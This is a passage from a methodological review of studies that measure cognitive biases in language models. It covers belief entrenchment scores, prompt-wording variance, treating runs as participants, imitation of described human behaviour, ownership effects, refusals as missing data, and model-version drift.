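| DeepSeek R1 | 0.021 | 0.050 | 0.068 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.034 | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.076 | 0.121 | 0.101 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.035 | 0.142 | 0.089 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.018 | 0.104 | 0.082 |

All of these scores are significantly above zero except GPT-4o's for forecasting. The effect of a single step is small. With a score of 0.1, a 20-point gap between two beliefs grows to 22 points, but it would grow to 32 if this happened at each of five steps.

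Telling the models to consider that they might be wrong changed the scores little overall. Telling them to argue only for their existing belief raised the average for forecasting, as it should if the score measures entrenchment, but made the score on paper decisions negative for three of the six models. He and colleagues report an average of 0.086 for step-by-step reasoning on paper decisions, which matches their individual scores only if those three negative scores are counted as positive. With the negative signs kept, the average is 0.057.

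He and colleagues also had each model debate a copy of itself. They conclude from an analysis of all three tasks that debate reduces entrenchment. Debate brought the forecasting scores close to zero, but on paper decisions the average score was 0.143, more than twice the average for step-by-step reasoning.

Some evidence links the score to the quality of a model's reasoning. On forecasting questions, predictions tended to be less accurate in conditions where the score was further from zero. He et al. found no such link for paper acceptance decisions, possibly because those decisions are themselves unreliable.

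### How measurement affects the score

Errors in the starting belief push the score down. If a measurement puts a belief ten points too high, the next one will probably be lower, which looks like a change of mind in the opposite direction. When errors in the two measurements are independent,

**measured slope = (true slope × variance of beliefs − variance of errors) / (variance of beliefs + variance of errors)**

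Suppose the beliefs have a standard deviation of 30 points and the errors have a standard deviation of 10, so the variances are 900 and 100. A perfectly rational model would score −100/1,000 = −0.1. A model with a true slope of 0.1 would score (90 − 100)/1,000 = −0.01 and look almost perfectly rational.

Errors of this kind can't explain the positive scores, and the true slopes may well be higher. But they make it risky to compare tasks. Forecasting could score lower than ChangeMyView because its starting beliefs are harder to measure or closer together, even if the models are equally open-minded on both tasks. The bias is smaller if the same error affects both measurements, because a shared error cancels out of the change and only shrinks the slope toward zero. A shared error is plausible here because one model rates all the steps together.

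A positive score can also have a harmless cause. A model's initial estimates may be too cautious, giving a 60% chance to things that are true 80% of the time and a 40% chance to things that are true 20% of the time. If reasoning moves these estimates to 80% and 20%, the slope will be strongly positive even though the model has become more accurate.

The biggest uncertainty is whether the score reflects the tested model's own beliefs. He et al. showed the model's reasoning to GPT-4o, as "an independent third-party observer", and used GPT-4o's probability after each step instead of the tested model's own confidence. A one-sided argument could make GPT-4o increasingly confident even if the tested model had been certain from the start. Two people's ratings of a small sample agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.72. The score is therefore a reasonable measure of how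 the text would affect a reader, but it can't show that the tested model's own confidence changed in the same way.

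## Confounds that affect all of these tests

Unlike the measurement errors specific to the Martingale Score, the confounds in this section can affect almost any comparison between a treatment and a control, whether the model is reading a three-sentence story or searching through documents.

### An effect of one particular wording

An effect measured with one treatment prompt and one control prompt may depend on their exact wording. Pagliaro (2026) measured this problem in a study of eleven biases in eight models, using a score called the Bias Strength Index. According to *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, the study divides the uncertainty in each result into a statistical part, which comes from sampling a limited number of answers, and a systematic part, which comes from how the prompt is written. The systematic part was larger for most of the biases.

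Many effects that looked substantial then failed a strict test that compares results across versions of the prompt. A second analysis, which used the individual trials, found the same effects significant. To see how both can be true, suppose that a researcher measures an effect with several wordings. Its uncertainty is roughly

**(standard error)² = (spread between wordings)² / number of wordings + (sampling error)²**

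More runs reduce only the sampling error. In the made-up example below, the average effect is 10 percentage points, its standard deviation across wordings is 15 points, and the model persists about half the time. As a rule of thumb, an effect is significant if it is at least twice its standard error.

| Wordings | Runs per condition | Sampling error | Error from wording | Standard error | Effect / standard error |
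|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 2,000 | 1.6 | 6.7 | 6.9 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 20,000 | 0.5 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 3.7 | 2.7 |

Someone who ignored the wording would divide 10 by 1.6 and report an overwhelming effect. Testing 15 more wordings would help, while ten times as many runs would make little difference. A test based on a handful of wordings can easily miss a real effect, so failing the strict test doesn't show that an effect is absent.

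Seryakov, a former particle physicist at CERN, makes the same distinction in a forum post and argues that AI research papers often leave out systematic uncertainty. The only general solution Seryakov offers is to test the assumptions behind each experiment.

One such assumption is that adding a message to a conversation matters only because of what the message says. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2026) separated the effect of an earlier user message's content from the effect of its presence. The presence of a message raised bias scores in seven of the eight models, including by 0.086 in Llama 3.1 8B, and lowered the score by 0.101 in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the Llama model, the biased content itself slightly lowered the score, by 0.035 on average, so a comparison with an empty conversation would probably have misrepresented the content's effect. Using a neutral message in the control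 condition solves this problem, much as a neutral history of equal length does for search agents.

The order of the answer options can also hide an effect. In *CogBias*, Huang and colleagues report that models chose the first option as often as 77% to 79% of the time. If the treatment and the control list the options in the same order, this habit mostly cancels out when they are compared. But it can still push both rates so close to 0% or 100% that an effect has little room to appear. Presenting every question in both orders would reveal this problem.

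More detailed prompts tend to make models look less biased. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) tested 45 models for eight biases and found that more detail improved resistance to bias by up to 14.9% in most cases. A test whose treatment prompt is more detailed than its control prompt could therefore understate a bias.

### Thousands of runs of one model

Researchers often treat each run as a participant. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) counts every request to a model as a participant, and *Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026) treats each session as a separate agent.

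Treating a thousand runs of the same prompt as a thousand subjects is a form of false replication, because the runs are all draws from one model's probabilities, whereas a thousand people would each bring a different history to the question. The runs show precisely how that model responds to that prompt, but they are much weaker evidence of how it would respond to another story, and no evidence of how a different model would respond.

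The 2,000 runs of o4-mini as a desperate finance executive are an extreme example because nearly all of them gave one of two answers. *The Bias is in the Details* drew its 2.8 million responses from 220 scenarios, which is about 280 responses per scenario for each model but only around 27 scenarios per bias. Counting scenarios instead of runs can change the conclusion, as with Kraishan's escalation result, which rested on only five scenarios and wasn't significant after correction.

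*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* includes an experiment in which treating runs of one model as separate people reversed the result. In the false-consensus effect, people overestimate how many others share their preferences. Bose asked simulated participants to state a preference and estimate what percentage of the other participants shared it. The other participants were runs of the same model, and most gave the same answer. The model's estimates were closer to the modest majorities found among people, so it appeared to underestimate agreement by 3.8 to 18.5 percentage points. Bose attributes this to the artificial population and suggests comparing the estimates with an outside group.

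When each run is given a different personality to make the population more varied, the personality can determine the answer. Bose also tested whether a model was more likely to grant a burdensome request from someone who had done it a favour. With an agreeable personality the model always agreed, and with a disagreeable one it almost never did, whether or not there had been a favour, so the test could not show whether the favour itself had an effect.

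### Copying what people do

Researchers can name a famous experiment or invent a new story to help detect whether a model is recalling that experiment, but a model could also imitate people without recognising any particular test.

Yechiam and Tarabeih tested imitation directly by describing human behaviour in the prompt. They told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 72B about two currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas. In one version, the prompt described people as preferring 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas, 26 Tenits to 28 Tanas, and so on. The other version reversed the currencies. Each model then chose between a certain payment in one currency and a lottery that paid either 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas. The lottery carried no real risk because both prizes were worth the same.

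When the certain payment was also 10, 37.5% of runs accepted it in the currency people liked but not in the other. This is hardly a mistake, because the choice cost nothing and the model had no other way to break the tie. When the certain payment was only 5, imitating people's taste meant giving up half the money, and the share of runs that did so fell to 17.0%.

In the second study, people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, as anyone would if the currencies were equal, so their choices didn't show that they liked Tenits better. The models still favoured Tenits about as strongly as before, and again did so less when it was expensive. In every GPT-4o reply that Yechiam and Tarabeih reviewed, the model treated these choices as evidence that people liked Tenits better.

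The third study was about loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. The models read about an invented experiment in which people either avoided losses or sought gains. The models then accepted or rejected a series of coin tosses, each of which could win $6 or lose between $2 and $7. They copied whichever pattern they had read about, and whether the experiment had 43 participants or 10,583 made no detectable difference.

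The description of human behaviour affected GPT-4o more when a coin toss would win $6 or lose $5 than when it would win or lose $6. Rejecting the first toss costs 50 cents on average and rejecting the second costs nothing, so imitation here didn't simply decline as its cost rose. Yechiam and Tarabeih suggest that the model was already slightly averse to losses, so it switched from accepting to rejecting tosses at a possible loss a little below $6. If so, people's behaviour would have mattered most where the model was closest to undecided.

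In the last study, the models read the abstract of one of three reviews of loss-aversion research. GPT-4o weighted losses 1.79 times as heavily as gains after reading the abstract that reported the strongest effect, 1.04 times after the one that reported almost none, and 1.09 times with no abstract. Yechiam and Tarabeih conclude that papers describing a bias can become self-fulfilling. But the prompt included an instruction to answer using only the information provided, so GPT-4o may just have followed it.

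An experiment by Bini and colleagues is harder to explain that way. They gave twelve models a summary of well-known human errors in decisions about risk and told them to act as rational investors and avoid those errors. Rational answers fell by about 29%, and human-like ones rose by about 20%. Bini and colleagues suggest that the extra information overloaded the models. However, a four-step guide to making the same decisions rationally was also long, and it merely failed to help, so the description of human errors may itself have caused some of the decline.

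None of these experiments tested the sunk-cost effect, and all of them put the human behaviour in the prompt, where it is much more prominent than it would be in the training data. They do suggest a test, in which researchers tell a model either that people usually finish such projects or that they usually abandon them, and vary how much finishing would cost. If models imitate people less as the imitated choice gets worse, a model could copy people's sunk-cost errors in close decisions but not in stories where stopping is obviously better, like those Bose used.

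The way researchers ask for the answers may also affect the results. When GPT-4o judged all the coin tosses together instead of one at a time, the description of human behaviour changed its answers only on the $6-or-$6 toss, where copying people lost no money.

### Whose decision it was

Tests with ownership controls disagree about whether models favour their own earlier work:

| Test | Models | Who did the earlier work | Effect of ownership |
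|---|---|---|---|
| Same question asked twice | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma or another model | Seeing its own answer cut changes by 19.4 points; seeing another model's answer made no clear difference |
| Search along a dead end | Ten models | The agent or a previous assistant | No detected difference |
| Investment in a failing division | o4-mini | The model or a predecessor | $0.53 million *less* for its own choice, the reverse of the human pattern |
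| Written management decisions | 20 models | The model or someone else | Slightly less willing to change its own decision |
| Essay about Putin | GPT-4o | The model or the user | Ratings moved either way; the meaning is disputed |

The results don't fit the idea that ownership matters only when the model really did the work. Gemma and o4-mini both made their own first choices, but their results went in opposite directions. The 20 models only read that they had made a decision, and they still slightly preferred it.

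The amount of other information available to the model fits the results better. Gemma was often guessing, and its first answer gave it something to rely on. In the investment task, o4-mini could rely on each division's results. A search agent can look for the answer, so it has less need to rely on anyone's notes. Consistent with this, labelling a position as the model's own affected its responses to moral dilemmas, where there is no answer to look up, but made little difference when Ni replayed several sentences of correct reasoning that the model could judge for itself.

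This explanation is a guess. Gemma also kept visible answers when the prompt contained all the latitudes needed to answer, although that version had no ownership control. Researchers could test the explanation by asking the same model questions of varying difficulty and attributing its first answer either to itself or to another model.

Some of these effects may be unrelated to ownership, because several comparisons also changed something else, such as the warnings given to Gemma and o4-mini or what the essay implied about the user's opinion. Xiao and Yu's comparison is among the cleanest, since only a few words differed, and it showed no effect.

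But that comparison may have been a weak test, because the ownership labels were attached to written notes, which may not discourage a model from switching as its own tool calls do. Researchers could keep the tool calls in both versions and state in one that a different assistant had made them. If switching were equally rare in both, the cause would be the form of the history. If it were more common in the version with the statement, the label would matter.

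The tests also mostly use different models, which may explain some of the disagreement among their results. Running several of these controls on one model would be more informative than running one control on many models.

### Refusals and other missing answers

Models sometimes refuse to answer or decline to choose, and dropping those cases can create an apparent effect. Suppose a model runs 100 times in each condition of a sunk-cost test. Without the sunk cost, it continues 30 times and stops 70 times. With the sunk cost, it continues 30 times, stops 50 times and refuses 20 times. If the refusals are dropped, the rate of continuing rises from 30% to 37.5%, even though the model continued 30 times in both conditions.

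Researchers can calculate how much the missing answers could change the result. The effect would be zero if all 20 refusals had been decisions to stop, and 20 points if all had been decisions to continue. The data alone can't show where the true effect falls within that range.

Bose encountered this problem in an experiment on favouritism. In the original studies, people divided points between members of two arbitrary groups, such as admirers of the painters Klee and Kandinsky, and tended to favour their own group. When the prompt named the experiment, gpt-oss-120B refused 23.8% of the time without an assigned personality, 2.5% with an agreeable one and 1.9% with a skeptical one. Naming the experiment increased refusals when the groups were based on preference for a painter and reduced them when the groups were assigned by a coin flip.

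In the remaining answers, the version with no personality and the agreeable one showed modest favouritism, between 0.215 and 0.248 on a scale from −1 to 1. But because 23.8% of the allocations were missing, the true average without a personality could in principle be anywhere from about −0.07 to 0.43. Bose therefore treats the refusals as the main finding. The software initially recorded them as formatting errors because it didn't recognise the curly apostrophes in the model's apologies.

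Counting a refusal as an unbiased answer can hide a bias. In *CogBias*, a near-zero stereotype score came with a high refusal rate, so the score may reflect the model's refusals more than how it would have answered.

Differences in how often models decline to answer can also distort comparisons between them. When Xiao and Yu put the document supporting a wrong answer at the top of the search results, GLM-5 adopted that answer only 7.6 percentage points more often, the smallest clear effect in their experiment. But GLM-5 declined to choose any answer in 89% of trials, and these counted as not adopting the wrong one, so 7.6 points is a large change relative to the 11% of trials in which it did answer. MiniMax M2.5, with an effect of 66 points, declined in only 21% of trials. The gap between the two models therefore partly reflects how often they answer.

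Researchers can also try to prevent refusals. In their forecasting and investment tasks, Bini and colleagues added an instruction to always give a concrete number. This makes the data more complete, but some of the numbers may be guesses that the model would not otherwise have given. Yechiam and Tarabeih instead scored the 3.5% of cases in which GPT-4o chose neither option as halfway between the two, and got the same findings when they repeated the analysis without those cases.

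### Results from older models

Model versions can differ so much that a result from one is weak evidence about the next. Roth (2026), in *Experimenting on the psychology of LLMs*, quotes a study by Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim that gave three OpenAI models moral dilemmas. GPT-3.5 responded to instructions about which moral principles to apply but often refused to decide. GPT-4 essentially ignored an instruction to follow duties instead of consequences, while o3-mini followed it faithfully.

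Bini and colleagues looked for a trend across versions by testing three models from each of four families (GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama): a large model, a smaller one of the same generation and an older one. They asked all twelve models 16 questions from psychology, 100 times each. Six questions were about preferences, such as whether a model takes a sure gain but gambles to avoid an equivalent loss. The other ten were about beliefs, such as whether it considers how common something is when estimating a probability.

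Newer and larger models gave more rational answers to the questions about beliefs, but more human-like, less rational ones to the questions about preferences. The table shows two examples:

| Type of question | Older model | Newer small model | Newer large model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Preferences: human-like answers (Claude) | 1 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Beliefs: rational answers (Gemini) | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

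Bini and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback makes preferences more human-like, while more data and computing power improve beliefs. They didn't test either idea, and two model generations are little evidence of a trend.

The improvement in beliefs also depended on the task. When forecasting a series of random numbers, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro were close to rational one step ahead, but five steps ahead they overestimated how long patterns would last, as people do.

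The sunk-cost effect can involve both a preference (not wanting to waste money) and a belief (that the project will succeed), so it isn't obvious which trend sunk-cost results should follow across model generations. A researcher therefore can't assume that newer models have lost a bias found in an old model, or that they still lack one that the old model lacked.

Newer models have since replaced all twelve of these models and those used for many of the other findings. The essay experiments used GPT-4o, the imitation experiments used GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5, and the four investment studies used o4-mini. The main ownership control for repeated questions used Gemma 3 12B. The 20 models in the test of management decisions date from 2024 or earlier, and the original snowballing experiment used ChatGPT and GPT-4 in 2023. Most of the models used to repeat the political studies are also old.

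The studies of search agents and of biased analysis of medical records tested much newer models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, though even these now have successors. Differences in results could therefore come from the test design or from the age of the models. For example, search agents may show no ownership effect because of how the test works, or because newer models are less influenced by who did the earlier work. Repeating the latitude questions on the models that Xiao and Yu tested would help to separate these explanations.
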